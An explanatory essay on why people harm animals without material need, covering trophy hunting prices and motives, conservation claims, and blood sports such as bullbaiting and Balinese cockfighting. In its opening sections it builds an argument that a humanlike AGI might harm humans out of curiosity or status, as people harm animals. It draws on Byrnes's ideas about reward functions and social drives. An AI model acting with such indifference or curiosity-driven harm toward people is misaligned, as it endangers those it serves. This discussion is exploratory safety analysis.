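# Harm to animals from curiosity, sport and display, and what it suggests about humanlike AGI

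## What is harm without material need, and what could it show about AI?

People harm animals for many reasons that have little to do with staying alive. Hunters cross continents to shoot wild sheep for their horns, crowds watch dogs or cocks fight, zoos keep animals on show, and laboratories operate on animals to learn how brains work. Other uses feed people or protect them from dangerous drugs. The two kinds of use are often hard to separate, partly because defenders of almost any practice can point to somebody who makes a living from it.

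Most debate about these practices concerns the animals, but some writers on artificial intelligence are also interested in what they suggest about machines. If people harm weaker creatures without gaining anything they need, a machine with humanlike motives and more power than humans might do the same to us.

### Material need

Ordinary usage does not settle what counts as a need. *Broad, subjective, relative*, a study of how ordinary speakers understand "basic needs", found that their concept is all three. Philosophers define needs more strictly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, David Wiggins separates instrumental needs, which serve whatever purpose a person has, from categorical needs, which a person must meet to avoid harm. An arsonist's need for a match is only instrumental. Wiggins adds that the needs with moral weight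 are scarcely substitutable, meaning that little else will do instead.

Material need here means depending on an act for food, safety, health or livelihood when no adequate substitute is available. Some philosophers define need more broadly. David Braybrooke's list of basic needs includes recreation and social recognition, and a trophy hunter could claim both. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a need from the particular things that satisfy it. One person meets the need for recreation with music and another with mountain walks, so even on Braybrooke's list, a trophy hunter does not need to kill an animal. Harry Frankfurt's account is harder to reconcile with this definition. On his account, people need whatever satisfies a desire they cannot get rid of, such as an addiction. A man with an incurable craving to hunt would therefore have a need in Frankfurt's sense, but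 not a material need.

Three tests help apply the definition: whether the actor depends on the act, whether there is an adequate substitute, and whether the actor would pay to do it instead of being paid. Willingness to pay proves little alone, because people also pay for things they need, such as bread and insulin. The payment test helps identify someone who spends money on the act itself and gets nothing material back.

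| Case | Dependence | Adequate substitute | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence hunter | Yes, for food | Often none at a bearable price | Spends money to get meat |
| Paying trophy hunter | No | Yes, other recreation | Pays a high fee for the hunt |
| Legally required safety test | Yes, for the right to sell a product and often for patients' safety | Varies from test to test | A cost the company would gladly shed |
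| Experiment on a theoretical question | Seldom on that experiment | Sometimes another method, nearly always another question | A funder pays the scientist |

Rural Alaska is about the clearest case of need in a rich country. *Subsistence Uses of Resources in Alaska* (DeSantis and Ward, 2023), a report for the US Congress, puts the wild harvest of rural Alaskans at roughly 18,000 tons a year, more than half of it fish. Many villages lack regular access to shops, and food can be flown in, but it is expensive and a household may be unable to afford it. The U.S. Code defines subsistence uses largely by what the household does with the catch: food, shelter, fuel, clothing, tools, transportation. An Alaskan game law of 1902 came closer to a test of need, exempting miners, explorers and travellers on a journey "when in need of food".

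Trophy hunters fail all three tests because they end the hunt poorer and no better fed or safer than before. In trophy hunting, the hunter selects an animal for its size, horns, rarity or danger and usually keeps part of it. *Guiding Principles on Trophy Hunting as a Tool for Creating Conservation Incentives* (International Union for Conservation of Nature, 2012) includes the high fee in its definition and explicitly excludes subsistence hunting.

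Safety tests are harder to classify. A company has to pass them to sell a new drug, and patients need somebody to have checked the drug, but whether the tests require animals depends on the available technology. The UK government's November 2025 strategy, *Replacing animals in science*, sorts tests into "baskets" by how ready their replacements are. According to a summary by the Humane Research Trust, a charity, the basket for rapid replacement holds skin and eye irritation tests and the rabbit test for fever-causing contaminants, while tests for hormone disruption in fish have no validated alternative yet. In September 2026 the US drug regulator, the FDA (2026), issued a rule clarifying that companies can use non-animal methods, where appropriate, to check a drug's safety before people take it. So an animal test can meet a material need one year and not the next, even though the procedure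 and the animal's experience stay the same.

A legal duty to test on animals is also weaker evidence of need than it looks. Humane World for Animals' *Animals still being tested for nothing in the EU, new findings show* cites a peer-reviewed paper arguing that some tests required under EU law may yield no useful information. Both sources have a cause to advance, since Humane World for Animals is a campaign group and the paper was written by members of a collaboration for animal-free testing. Still, there is a real possibility that some companies cannot trade without running a test that protects nobody.

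Experiments on theoretical questions are part of basic research, which scientists do to gain understanding, without a specific application as the immediate aim. *Technology alternatives to animals in life sciences research* (2026), a briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science office, reports 2.64 million regulated procedures on animals in the UK in 2024. About half were for "discovery research" into biological processes, compared with 22% for regulatory purposes. A biologist who wants to know how a songbird remembers a melody does not depend on the answer. The biologist earns a salary, but studying another question would usually earn the same salary, so pay doesn't explain why the biologist studies this one. Curiosity is an obvious possible reason, and ambition is another.

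### Why the motive is the thing to study

The people involved in each of these cases can have different reasons for taking part. The Cawston Game Ranch in Zimbabwe, a case study attached to the briefing paper *Trophy Hunting*, takes 68% of its gross revenue from hunting and employs 41 people. A guide on such a ranch hunts for a wage, perhaps the only one available, while the client pays for the pleasure of hunting. IUCN's *Informing decision on trophy hunting* points out that trophy hunting also overlaps with hunting for food. Subsistence hunting, in turn, is not only about food. DeSantis and Ward report that some Alaska Native communities dislike the word "subsistence" because it leaves out the place of hunting in their culture, religion and social life.

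Research has the same mixture, spread over time. According to the UK government's strategy, animal use has provided insights into biology and contributed to life-saving drugs. A study that began as pure curiosity may prove, decades later, to have supplied one of those insights. The later medicine is a real benefit, but it cannot have been the motive of a scientist who did not foresee it.

The question of whether "trophy hunting" or "animal research" meets a material need therefore has several answers. It is better to consider each motive separately and ask what would happen without it. If a pension removed the guide's need to work, the client would hire another guide, but if the client no longer wanted the trophy, that hunt would not happen. Abundance, a condition in which an agent can meet its material needs at negligible cost, would therefore remove the guide's reason for hunting but not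 the client's.

Philosophers also distinguish instrumental motives, wanting something as a means to another end, from terminal motives, wanting it for itself. Non-material motives can be instrumental too. The guide kills to earn a wage, and a client who kills to impress friends is also using the animal as a means, but the client's end is admiration, which no amount of food or money supplies. Abundance therefore removes the reason for harm when the final end is material, but not necessarily when it is admiration, excitement or knowledge.

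### Three relations between a motive and the harm

Sometimes the actor's aim is to harm the animal, and the act fails unless the animal is killed, hurt or frightened. A hunter who pays to kill a lion has failed if it walks away, even if the hunter prefers a clean shot to a slow death.

Harm can also be an accepted side effect. A toxicologist wants a measurement, knows that getting it makes animals suffer, and accepts the suffering as a drawback. The term "side effect" fits less well when the injury is the procedure itself, as when a researcher damages part of a brain to see what the animal can no longer do. Even then, the researcher wants the knowledge and would gladly get it another way.

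Harm can also come from indifference, when the actor wants something else and doesn't consider the animal's welfare. Most people treat bacteria this way, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

We can distinguish the three attitudes by imagining that the actor is offered a harmless substitute that provides everything else they say they want. Someone who accepted the harm reluctantly takes the substitute, even if it is more expensive or takes more effort. Someone indifferent takes it if it is cheaper or more convenient, and someone who wanted the harm refuses it. People do move between these attitudes. Byrnes argues that whether we empathise with someone or shut them out depends a good deal on which feels better. If that is right, a technician who at first regrets an animal's distress could eventually stop noticing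 it.

### AGI, reward and drives

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. "General" does not mean all-powerful. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, Byrnes illustrates generality with the moon landing. Humans reached the moon by figuring things out, without an evolved instinct for space travel like the one birds have for building nests.

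Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical AGI that learns and chooses by principles similar to those of the human brain. It would not be a neuron-by-neuron copy of anyone's brain, and Byrnes also distinguishes it from an AGI built like today's large neural networks. Engineers might develop it by studying the brain or by discovering the same principles independently.

Byrnes's account of how such a system would come to want anything, in *Two subsystems*, starts from a division of labour in the brain. More than nine-tenths of the brain, including the cortex, starts life with no knowledge and learns from experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has built-in circuitry that steers this learning, in part by sending reward signals. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts and a human's might reward rising in status (Byrnes calls the example oversimplified), so broadly similar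 learning machinery ends up pursuing quite different things. In software, the reward function does this job by scoring what happens, which shapes what the system comes to want. The same learning algorithm can already master chess with one reward signal and Go with another.

Innate drives, such as hunger and curiosity, are built-in sources of reward or aversion, and they correspond to the components of a reward function. Learned desires develop from these drives. Wanting to get out of debt is a learned desire, since nobody is born with a concept of debt. The same behaviour can come from an innate drive or a learned desire. An AGI trying to invent a better solar cell might look for surprises because a curiosity drive makes surprise rewarding, or because it has learned from experience that surprises lead to better solar cells. Its curiosity would be terminal in the first case and instrumental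 in the second.

A brain-like AGI learns as people do, and a humanlike AGI is the special case whose motives also resemble ours. A brain-like AGI could instead have a reward function unlike any animal's, such as one that rewards the growth of a bank balance. Byrnes thinks this kind of outcome is likely unless somebody works to prevent it. He expects developers to include the drives that intelligence requires, probably including curiosity, but to leave out the social instincts because nobody yet knows how the brain implements them.

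The three relations between motive and harm also apply to such a system. A mind wants another's suffering only if something makes that suffering rewarding. Byrnes proposes that humans have a drive of this kind towards their enemies, and that designers can and should omit it. Indifference requires no drive, so a system is indifferent to human welfare by default unless something in its reward function or its learning makes that welfare matter to it.

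### The inference

The thought that AI might treat people as people treat animals has reached the general press. TIME quotes Marina Bolotnikova, writing in Vox, on how people cage, mutilate and kill animals "to suit our whims" and justify it by their superior intellect. The title of that essay, which the research blog beSpacific excerpted, puts the worry as a question: *What if AI treats humans the way we treat animals?* Set out as an argument, it runs:

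1. Humans with power over animals harm them without material need.
2. The motives responsible are part of human nature.
3. A humanlike AGI might share those motives.
4. Such an AGI might stand to humans as humans stand to animals.

The conclusion is that a humanlike AGI might harm humans out of curiosity, a desire for status or an interest in research, even if it had everything it needed. Because "might" appears twice in the premises, the argument does not establish how likely such harm is.

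The evidence on whether humans harm animals without material need comes from trophy hunting, animal fights, captive display and laboratory research. Each requires separating the motives that abundance would remove from those that would remain.

The claim about human nature needs more evidence, because even a common practice can result from poverty, custom or the conditions of a particular period. One source of evidence is the history of people exhibiting and experimenting on other people, which would suggest that the motives do not depend on the victim being an animal. Another is how these practices change as societies grow richer. If they decline, the motives may be weaker or easier to redirect than the premise implies.

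Whether an AGI would share the human motives for harm depends partly on which drives it would need in order to work at all and which its makers would choose to add. Curiosity is the test case because it seems both useful for intelligence and capable of leading to experiments on unwilling subjects. But humans also have restraints, such as what Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward, the pleasure of seeing a friend happy and the displeasure of seeing one suffer. An AGI that inherited the motives for harm might inherit these restraints too.

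Whether humans would stand to an AGI as animals stand to humans depends on how much power the AGI would have and what humans would be to it. Byrnes, in *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, likens the arrival of brain-like AGI to inviting a new intelligent species onto the planet. However, humans would have designed this species, and it would have learned about the world partly from them. No animal has that relationship to humans. A rival argument is that a powerful AI would gain nothing by exploiting humans and lose little by sparing them. The trophy hunter is an awkward case for that argument because the hunter paid a high fee to do harm that brought no material gain.

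## Why do people pay to kill animals they do not need?

A trophy hunter pays for a guided trip, the right to kill one or more chosen animals, and help getting the horns, skull or skin home. Hunters usually book through an outfitter, a company that organises the trip and handles the permits. Countries typically set quotas for trophy species, and many also regulate the weapon, the calibre and the use of guides (Hart, 2026, *Animals for Trophy Hunting*). Who sells the hunt depends on who controls the wildlife. South African landowners can own the game on their land, some Namibian communities run conservancies that oversee hunting on communal land, and the Tanzanian government auctions leases on large hunting blocks.

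The client and guide then look for a particular kind of animal. An area may hold thousands of Cape buffalo but only a handful of old bulls whose horns have the thick, rounded bases that hunters prize. After the kill, the outfitter arranges to ship the trophy abroad, which for many species requires permits under CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species. The meat usually goes to local people or the hunter.

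Prices run from the cost of an ordinary holiday to that of a large house. Hart's examples include:

| What the client buys | Price |
|---|---|
| Seven days with full board and four common antelope species | $2,400 |
| One captive-bred lion in South Africa | About $8,000 or less |
| A 28-day safari in Tanzania | $165,000, plus a fee for each animal shot |
| A permit for one mule deer in Arizona | $725,000 at auction |
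| A permit for one bighorn sheep | $1.3 million at auction, January 2025 |

Nobody has a complete count of the animals killed by paying hunters. *Disproportionate regulation of wildlife trade* (Challender, Mallon and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 516,000 trophies from about 391,000 wild animals were traded internationally between 2000 and 2022, or some 17,000 animals a year. This leaves out trophies that never crossed a border and species not listed under CITES, including many common antelopes. In South Africa alone, foreign hunters shot 40,508 animals in 2024, according to environment department figures cited in *The impact of trophy hunting* (Rutti, 2026). The journalist Adam Cruise, a critic of the industry, draws on the same department's statistics in *Conservation by the bullet*. He counts 627 lions among the animals killed that year and reports 7,756 foreign clients, more than 95%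 of them from North America and Europe. That makes about five animals per client.

These clients are mostly well-off older men. NWU's *R15,456 billion*, a report from North-West University in South Africa, describes a 2022 survey of 415 international hunters, of whom 89% were male. Their average age was 57, and they had typically hunted in South Africa at least three times in ten years. Another of the university's reports, NWU's *R44 billion*, puts their average spending at $32,663 a trip, which is too much for food to be the motive.

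### Killing as a costly signal

One explanation from evolutionary anthropology is costly signalling, which means showing a quality such as wealth or skill through an act that those who lack it would find difficult. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that animals do this. A male bird that sings in the open exposes himself to predators, and only a bird in good condition can run that risk and survive.

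The logic fits in one line. Let *B* be the benefit of convincing an audience that you have the quality, and let the display cost *c*(strong) to someone who has it and *c*(weak) to someone who does not. The display is reliable when

*c*(strong) < *B* < *c*(weak)

because it is then worth the trouble only for the strong. The expense is what makes the display believable. If some invention brings *c*(weak) below *B*, the weak will start displaying too, and the audience can no longer tell them apart.

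*Why men trophy hunt* (Darimont, Codding and Hawkes, 2017) applies this idea to hunters who pay for their kills. It starts from the puzzle that men in many hunter-gatherer societies go after large animals they often fail to catch, and that other people eat most of the meat when they succeed. Among the Meriam of Australia, men, women and children all collect green turtles that come ashore to lay eggs, but only men hunt turtles at sea, where they have to dive into dangerous water. Most of the catch from these hunts goes to the rest of the community, but successful hunters gain social recognition, marry earlier and have more surviving children. The Maasai of eastern Africa also give prestige to the man who first spears a lion.

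Darimont and colleagues argue that the carcass in these cases is a signal as well as food. Because the hunt is difficult, rivals and possible allies can learn something about the hunter from a successful hunt. The researchers point to similar features in modern trophy hunting. Hunters often kill carnivores that nobody will eat, so nutrition or a duty to share meat can't easily explain the hunt. They pose for photographs and prepare the head or hide for display. They also make sacrifices, although these have changed. A client with a modern rifle seldom faces much danger or difficulty, but hunts for endangered species can be extremely expensive, and even someone hunting ordinary deer gives up time and meat by passing over smaller animals to wait for a big one. Darimont and colleagues conclude that the trophy may honestly signal the hunter's social and economic standing without showing any remarkable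 physical ability.

Much of this is conjecture, as the paper acknowledges. The Meriam evidence includes marriages and children, but nobody has comparable data for trophy hunters, and it is unclear what they gain apart from status. The paper suggests that their audience is family, friends, colleagues, fellow members of hunting clubs and people on social media, but there is no detailed evidence for this. It also predicts that clubs give more status for larger and rarer animals, but does not measure it.

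The reason a desire evolved can also differ from what a person has in mind. "Whether they realize it or not, they're likely hunting for status," Darimont said in the University of Victoria's *Why do men trophy hunt?*, the press release for the paper. A hunter might feel only excitement at the sight of a huge bear and never think about an audience. If the theory is right, that excitement exists because it brought status to the hunter's ancestors, but the hunter still wants the bear for its own sake. The desire would be terminal, and pointing out that nobody is watching would not necessarily remove it.

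### A test with 721 prices

If hunters value animals that are hard to hunt, guides should be able to charge more for them. *Trophy hunters pay more to target larger-bodied carnivores* (Mihalik, Bateman and Darimont, 2019) tests this with 721 advertised prices for 15 large North American mammals, collected from 471 guiding businesses across 43 states, provinces and territories. To make the prices comparable, the study leaves out fenced and baited hunts, subtracts the cost of charter flights and government licence fees where the price included them, and calculates a price per day.

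Researchers expected prices to be higher for animals that were large, rare or carnivorous, or that were described as difficult or dangerous to hunt in the record book of Safari Club International (SCI), a large hunting organisation.

| Expected to raise the price | What the prices showed |
|---|---|
| Large body | In carnivores, a rise from about $550 to $1,800 a day; in hoofed animals, about $900 at any size |
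| Being a carnivore | No general premium: the smallest carnivores cost less than hoofed animals |
| Rarity | No meaningful effect |
| SCI description as difficult or dangerous | No meaningful effect |

So the theory passed one part of its test, and Mihalik and colleagues suggest why it failed on rarity and danger. Few of the animals were rare where guides offered them, and clients from far away may not know a species' status in a particular province. Earlier studies that used global rankings did find higher prices for rarer wild sheep, antelopes and African cats. Clients also probably know that a guided hunt with a good rifle is fairly safe, even if the species is described as dangerous in the record book.

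The evidence for this prediction is weaker than 721 prices might suggest. Only five of the species were carnivores (mountain lion, wolf, and black, brown and polar bear), so the rise in price with size depends on a comparison of five kinds of animal. A simpler statistical model, which used body size without separating carnivores from hoofed animals, did nearly as well as the best one. The biggest bears also live in remote northern places where everything costs more. The study found no evidence that latitude explained the prices, but its data were too coarse to measure the local cost of living directly.

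Auction prices also complicate the carnivore result. The record permits in Hart's examples were for a sheep and a deer, both edible. The two findings don't contradict each other, because Mihalik and colleagues removed permit fees from their prices. But the auctions suggest that scarcity can make a plant-eater as desirable as a bear. Hart compares the top of the market to Veblen goods, luxuries that people want more because they are expensive and exclusive.

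Other evidence comes from what hunters post online. Mihalik and colleagues describe a 2015 study of hunting photographs by Child and Darimont, in which men posing with carnivores were more likely to show a "true smile", a sign of real pleasure, than men posing with herbivores. In a 2017 study of online forums by Ebeling-Schuld and Darimont, men used the language of achievement more often about carnivores than about hoofed animals. Both findings suggest that hunters find dangerous-looking prey especially satisfying. They don't show whether that satisfaction depends on an audience, since people can be proud of doing something difficult alone, and those who post hunting photographs are probably keener than most to be seen.

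The hunter-gatherer evidence is contested. Some researchers dispute that Hadza men in Tanzania hunt inefficiently, and others have found that Hadza and Ache men care more about feeding people than about showing off. *Costly signaling and the handicap principle in hunter-gatherer research* (2019), a critical review, points out that anthropologists and zoologists developed their versions of the theory separately, and argues that the work on foragers puts too much emphasis on showing that behavior is costly. Many costly activities are not signals, such as spending years restoring a boat in secret.

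Guided hunting raises a further problem. If the guide finds the animal and the client shoots it from a safe distance, almost anyone with enough money can get the photograph, so it no longer proves courage or skill. Mihalik and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that clients may be buying the means to deceive their audience. To people who know what such hunts cost, though, the trophy is still a reliable sign of wealth, much like an expensive watch.

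### What hunters say they want

Hunters usually describe their reasons differently. Darimont and colleagues cite research, going back to Hendee's work in 1974, on the "multiple satisfactions" hunters get from companionship, appreciation of nature and achievement. Even the Monthly Review essay *Against Trophy Hunting* (2016) accepts that North Americans also hunt for meat, for recreation and to spend time with family and friends. Many hunters learned from a parent and hope to teach a child. These are serious reasons, and most people would recognise them from fishing, climbing or sailing.

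*Meditations on Hunting*, which the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in 1942, gives the best-known philosophical account of why people hunt for sport. Ortega thought hunting freed people from the routines of modern life and returned them to an older relation with the natural world. The hunter has to be alert to everything, because the animal might be anywhere and is alert too. The animal must also have a real chance of escape, so as weapons improved, sportsmen accepted limits on how they used them. Ortega did not think killing was the purpose in itself, and wrote that "one kills in order to have hunted". But he thought the hunt would be a sham without the possibility of a kill, and he dismissed the suggestion that hunters should take photographs instead.

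This is a better defence than saying that hunters just like being outdoors, since they could go for a walk instead. It also explains why the usual harmless substitutes fail. A hunter of Ortega's kind may be distressed by a bad shot but would still refuse a day's tracking that was certain to end with a photograph rather than a kill.

Ortega's account explains hunting better than it explains trophies. South African farms also sell hunts for female antelope and for males with unremarkable horns, and a client could stalk these with the same friends in the same landscape. Meat explains hunts abroad even less well, because export restrictions often prevent clients from taking it home. Old males with large horns are often harder to find, which makes the hunt more demanding. Achievement is therefore a serious alternative to status as an explanation, and the forum study found it prominent among hunters'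 satisfactions.

Hunting captive-bred lions is harder to explain by a desire for skill or closeness to nature. In South Africa, breeders raise lions in captivity and operators release them for clients to shoot. The law forbids "canned" hunts in small enclosures, but Hart notes that a client can still shoot a captive-bred lion in 1,000 hectares or more of bush. Hunting a wild lion costs far more. Some buyers may not know or care where the animal came from, but a person who knowingly chooses a captive-bred lion gives up most of what Ortega valued in hunting and still gets a lion. Nobody can tell from the official figures how common that choice is because, as Cruise points out, the hunting registers do not distinguish wild lions from captive-bred ones.

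The market for trophies also affects animals long before anyone shoots them. American deer farmers breed white-tailed bucks with exaggerated antlers, and some South African ranchers breed black impala and golden wildebeest for their unusual colours. Hart lists concerns about this breeding, including intensive farming conditions, reduced genetic diversity and susceptibility to disease. In wild herds, killing old males can have an effect out of proportion to their number. Older elephant bulls, for example, seem to teach younger ones how to behave.

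Challender and colleagues leave open whether taking the trophy home is hunters' main motive, though they think import bans would probably reduce trophy hunting substantially. South Africa went without new export quotas for elephant, black rhino and leopard trophies after 2021, and the industry claimed that this had lost it up to 2.25 billion rand in direct revenue over five years, according to BusinessTech's *New laws coming for R44 billion industry in South Africa* (2026). If that is roughly right, many clients would not pay full price for a hunt if they could not export the trophy. However, the claim came from people who were lobbying for the quotas, and clients could have gone to another country for the same hunt. The government has since set quotas for 2026 and 2027, which allAfrica's *Who Owns SA's Wildlife?* (2026) criticises as part of a transfer of public wildlife into private hands.

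### What the fee pays for

Many hunters and conservationists argue that trophy hunting helps conserve wildlife. Wild animals eat crops, kill livestock and occasionally kill people, so a farmer who earns nothing from them has good reason to replace them with cattle. Hunting fees give landowners and villages a reason to keep both the animals and their habitat.

The best cases are impressive. In northern Pakistan, the endangered markhor, a wild goat with corkscrew horns, recovered substantially under a programme that sells a few expensive hunts and shares the money locally. Challender and colleagues report that one permit sold for $186,000 and that 80% went to the rural community. Hunting revenue largely funds the Bubye Valley Conservancy in Zimbabwe, which protects more than 3,700 square kilometres and healthy populations of lions and rhinos. Hunting can also work where few tourists want to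 go. Even in Timbavati, a South African reserve with plenty of visitors, 46 hunters brought in more than three times as much in 2016 as the conservation levies from about 24,000 photographic tourists. (That comparison leaves out whatever the tourists spent on lodges and guides.)

In a wider review, Hayley Clements of Stellenbosch University and her colleagues also found mostly positive outcomes. They screened more than 1,000 papers and found 89 that assessed how trophy hunting affects nature or people in sub-Saharan Africa. *Trophy hunting study finds positive outcomes* (Bega, 2026) reports that 65% of the documented outcomes were positive, 26% negative and 9% ambiguous. For habitat, the positive share was 92%, according to the headline *'Trophy' Hunting Boosts Habitat Conservation in Africa 92 Percent of the Time* (Krebs, 2026). These are shares of published findings, not the odds that a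 given hunt does good, because researchers may not have studied typical places. Results also differed sharply depending on who controlled the wildlife and the money.

Trophy hunting does not seem to be driving species to extinction, though people often say it is. Challender and colleagues checked 332 traded species and subspecies against the IUCN Red List and found that trophy hunting was not likely to be a major threat to any of them, but was or had been a likely or possible local threat to some populations of eight. However, CIC, an international body that supports hunting, reports a finding that sport hunting has done damage where quotas were set without reliable population estimates and local communities had no part in it.

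Critics have a stronger case about who gets the money. In Namibia, trophy hunting brings in about $11 per person per year. Challender and colleagues call this important to people who live on a few dollars a day. *Securing rural livelihoods* (Symonds-Mayes, 2026) emphasises the millions that reach the conservancies as a whole. But Cruise found that only 101 of South Africa's 2,786 registered professional hunters in 2022 came from previously disadvantaged communities. Studies have measured hunting revenue but often have not established where it went, according to an article in The Conversation about a worldwide review.

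Large national totals can mislead too. North-West University's study estimated that hunting tourism contributes $2.5 billion a year to the South African economy. The estimate drew on questionnaires from 414 international and 1,864 domestic hunters and included knock-on effects as well as direct spending (Daily Maverick, 2025). International hunters spent only $169 million directly, against $718 million for local hunters, many of whom may hunt for meat. The campaign group HSI, now Humane World for Animals, cites a review of eight African countries in which trophy hunters contributed at most about 0.03% of GDP. Hart fairly replies that a small share of GDP can still sustain a remote village or reserve.

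HSI also reports that 83% of the trophies South Africa exports come from captive-bred animals, non-native species, or species without a scientifically based management plan. This weakens the conservation defence more than HSI's other main figure does. A fee for a captive-bred lion may support a business, but it does little for wild lions. Campaigners have an interest in such figures, and some researchers on the other side have ties to Jamma International. It has funded several of Challender's co-authors, though not the Challender study, and Clements's research chair is named after it. Overall, the evidence supports the conservation defence for well-run hunts of wild animals on land that would otherwise become farmland, but gives much less support to the trade as a whole.

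### Cecil, and why the client pays

In 2015 a dentist from Minnesota killed a lion named Cecil in Zimbabwe. He pursued the lion for many hours with a bow and arrow, and the hunters then skinned and beheaded it. The killing drew perhaps the most media coverage ever given to a wild animal. Much of the policy debate that followed was about whether such hunts help or harm lions as a species, and Darimont and colleagues complained that the debate ignored the hunters' behaviour.

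A wish to support conservation doesn't explain why the dentist wanted to kill a lion, because he could have donated the same money to patrols against poachers. If every dollar from the hunt went to those patrols, Zimbabwe's lions might be better off, and the government might be right to allow hunts like it. But a client who chooses to hunt when he could donate wants something besides conservation.

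The choice of weapon suggests the same thing. A hunt with a rifle would have raised the same kind of fee and probably killed the lion sooner. A bow suits someone who wants the kill to be difficult, and here that prolonged the lion's ordeal. Wanting difficulty fits the signalling theory, but it fits Ortega's point about restraint in weapons just as well, so we cannot tell from the bow whether the dentist wanted admiration or a private sense of achievement.

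Conservation can still influence a client. Some hunters may choose a well-managed conservancy over a badly managed one, or give up hunting if they learn that it endangers a species. Others may value the conservation argument mainly because it lets them enjoy the hunt with a clear conscience. North-West University's *First-of-its-kind hunting study sheds light on hunters’ perspective* reports that hunters in the university's survey believed they were actively helping rural communities, and there is no reason to think they were lying. But a belief that hunting does good only gives people a reason to think it permissible, so the wish to hunt must come from something else.

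The conservation case for hunting does not depend on the client's motives, because a vain client's money pays for a ranger as well as anyone else's does. People who think it wrong to kill animals for sport can object to the hunt whatever it funds, but they cannot infer from the client's motives that the habitat would be safer without the fee.

One way to test the status explanation is to look at how hunters respond to public anger. Darimont and colleagues predicted that boasting about lion hunts on social media fell after Cecil's death, because shame cancels the status that a trophy would otherwise bring. A fall in boasting would not be enough to support the explanation unless the hunts also became less attractive, since people who hunt for private satisfaction might also keep quiet to avoid abuse. The effect of public anger would also depend on whose opinion the hunter cares about. SCI's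 World Hunting Award requires 11 Grand Slam awards, 17 Inner Circle awards at the diamond level and two further honours, and a member who has spent years collecting them may care more about other members' admiration than strangers' disgust.

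## Why do people watch animals fight and die?

Blood sports are entertainments in which people make animals fight, or chase, injure or kill them. Unlike trophy hunters, who do their own shooting, most people at a blood sport never touch an animal. They buy a ticket or place a bet, and take no trophy home. The suffering may attract them, but these events also offer danger, skill, gambling and company, and it takes some work to tell which of these draws a crowd.

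### Four spectacles

Roman politicians put on beast shows to win support, and emperors later did the same to stay popular. Hunters with spears killed lions, bears and antelope in the arena, and attendants sometimes chained two animals together, such as a bull and a bear, so that they had to fight. The historian Cassius Dio wrote that 9,000 animals died in the games that opened the Colosseum in AD 80, though ancient totals may be exaggerated. The sponsor paid for the show, and the crowd, seated by rank, usually got in free to see rare and expensive animals. When Marcus Caelius Rufus was due to put on games in Rome, he wrote repeatedly to Cicero, who was governing a province in what is now southern Turkey, to ask for panthers.

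In Shakespeare's London, keepers at the Bear Garden chained a bear to a stake and set mastiffs on it, sending in fresh dogs to replace those the bear crippled or killed. Because bears were expensive, the keepers usually stopped the fight before the bear died so that they could use it again. Some bears, such as Sackerson and Harry Hunks, became famous. Standing room cost a penny, and spectators could bet on the outcome. The audience ranged from apprentices to Elizabeth I, who entertained foreign ambassadors with baitings.

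Cockfighting costs much less to stage, and gamblers have paid for much of it. Owners usually fit the birds with metal spurs, so wounds are deep and many fights end in death. In Britain, two teams of birds often fought a series of matches, and people bet on each match and on the overall result. In a "battle royal", organisers let many cocks loose at once, and the last one standing won.

At a Spanish bullfight, three matadors usually kill six bulls in an afternoon, taking about twenty minutes for each. A picador on a padded horse drives a lance into the muscle behind the bull's neck, and assistants plant pairs of barbed sticks in its shoulders. The matador then leads the bull through passes with a red cloth and tries to kill it with a sword thrust between the shoulder blades. A good thrust brings the bull down quickly, but a poor one may pierce a lung, and the matador then has to try again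 or sever the spinal cord with another blade. Ticket sales pay for much of this, and some places add public subsidies. Many spectators are tourists, but the regulars are connoisseurs who argue about a matador's style and wave white handkerchiefs when they think he has earned one of the bull's ears.

### What the Balinese were betting on

The most famous study of a blood sport is *Deep Play* (Geertz, 2005), an essay on the Balinese cockfight first published in 1972. Clifford Geertz, an American anthropologist, moved to a Balinese village with his wife in 1958. The villagers ignored them for about ten days, but began talking to them after police raided an illegal cockfight and the couple ran away with everyone else.

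Before a cockfight, a handler ties a razor-sharp steel spur, four or five inches long, to each bird's leg. The birds usually attack at once, and one soon stabs the other with its spur. If they refuse to fight, the handlers shut them together under a wicker cage. After a bird is stabbed, the handlers separate the two for a little over two minutes, while the wounded bird's handler blows into its mouth and packs its wounds with medicine to prepare it for another round. The bird that dies first loses, and the winner's owner takes its carcass home to eat.

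The two owners make a central bet, always at even money, and several relatives and allies help each owner put up his stake. Spectators around the ring bet with one another, always at odds between 10–9 and 2–1. A man who shouts "five" wants to back the weaker bird at 5–4, putting up four ringgits (a unit of money) against another man's five. A labourer earned about 3 ringgits a day. In the 57 matches for which Geertz had reliable figures, the central bet averaged 85 ringgits and reached as much as 500.

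Nobody wants to stake 500 ringgits at even money on the weaker bird. So the larger the central bet, the more trouble people take to match the birds, and if one still looks stronger they fix its spur at a slightly worse angle. An even match is harder to predict, which makes it more exciting and attracts more side bets. Geertz concluded that the Balinese use the central bet to create a fight worth watching. His results fit this loosely (the rows in the table overlap):

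| Central bet | Favourite won | Underdog won |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 ringgits | 7 | 7 |
| Over 60 ringgits | 12 | 11 |
| 60 ringgits or less | 21 | 13 |
| Under 40 ringgits | 19 | 10 |

Favourites won 52% of the matches above 60 ringgits and 62% of the rest. With so few matches, that gap could easily be chance, so Geertz's observations of what people did are better evidence of careful matching.

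The term "deep play" comes from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who used it for gambling at stakes so high that taking part is irrational. Suppose a man with £1,000 bets £500 at even money. He will end up with £1,500 or £500, so on average he loses nothing, but each pound matters more to him when he has fewer. If every doubling of his wealth improves his life by the same amount, taking the bet is only as good for him as having £866 for sure (the square root of 1,500 × 500). The bet is equally bad for an opponent with the same fortune.

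Geertz argues that people play anyway because in the big fights they are mainly staking their status. A man almost never bets against a relative's cock, even when he expects it to lose. Men who have formally broken off relations bet heavily against each other. Owners accept no outsiders' money in the central bet. Years later, they remember whose bird they beat but seldom how much they won. Serious cockfighters look down on people who come for the money, most of whom ruin themselves. For serious players, gains and losses roughly even out over time.

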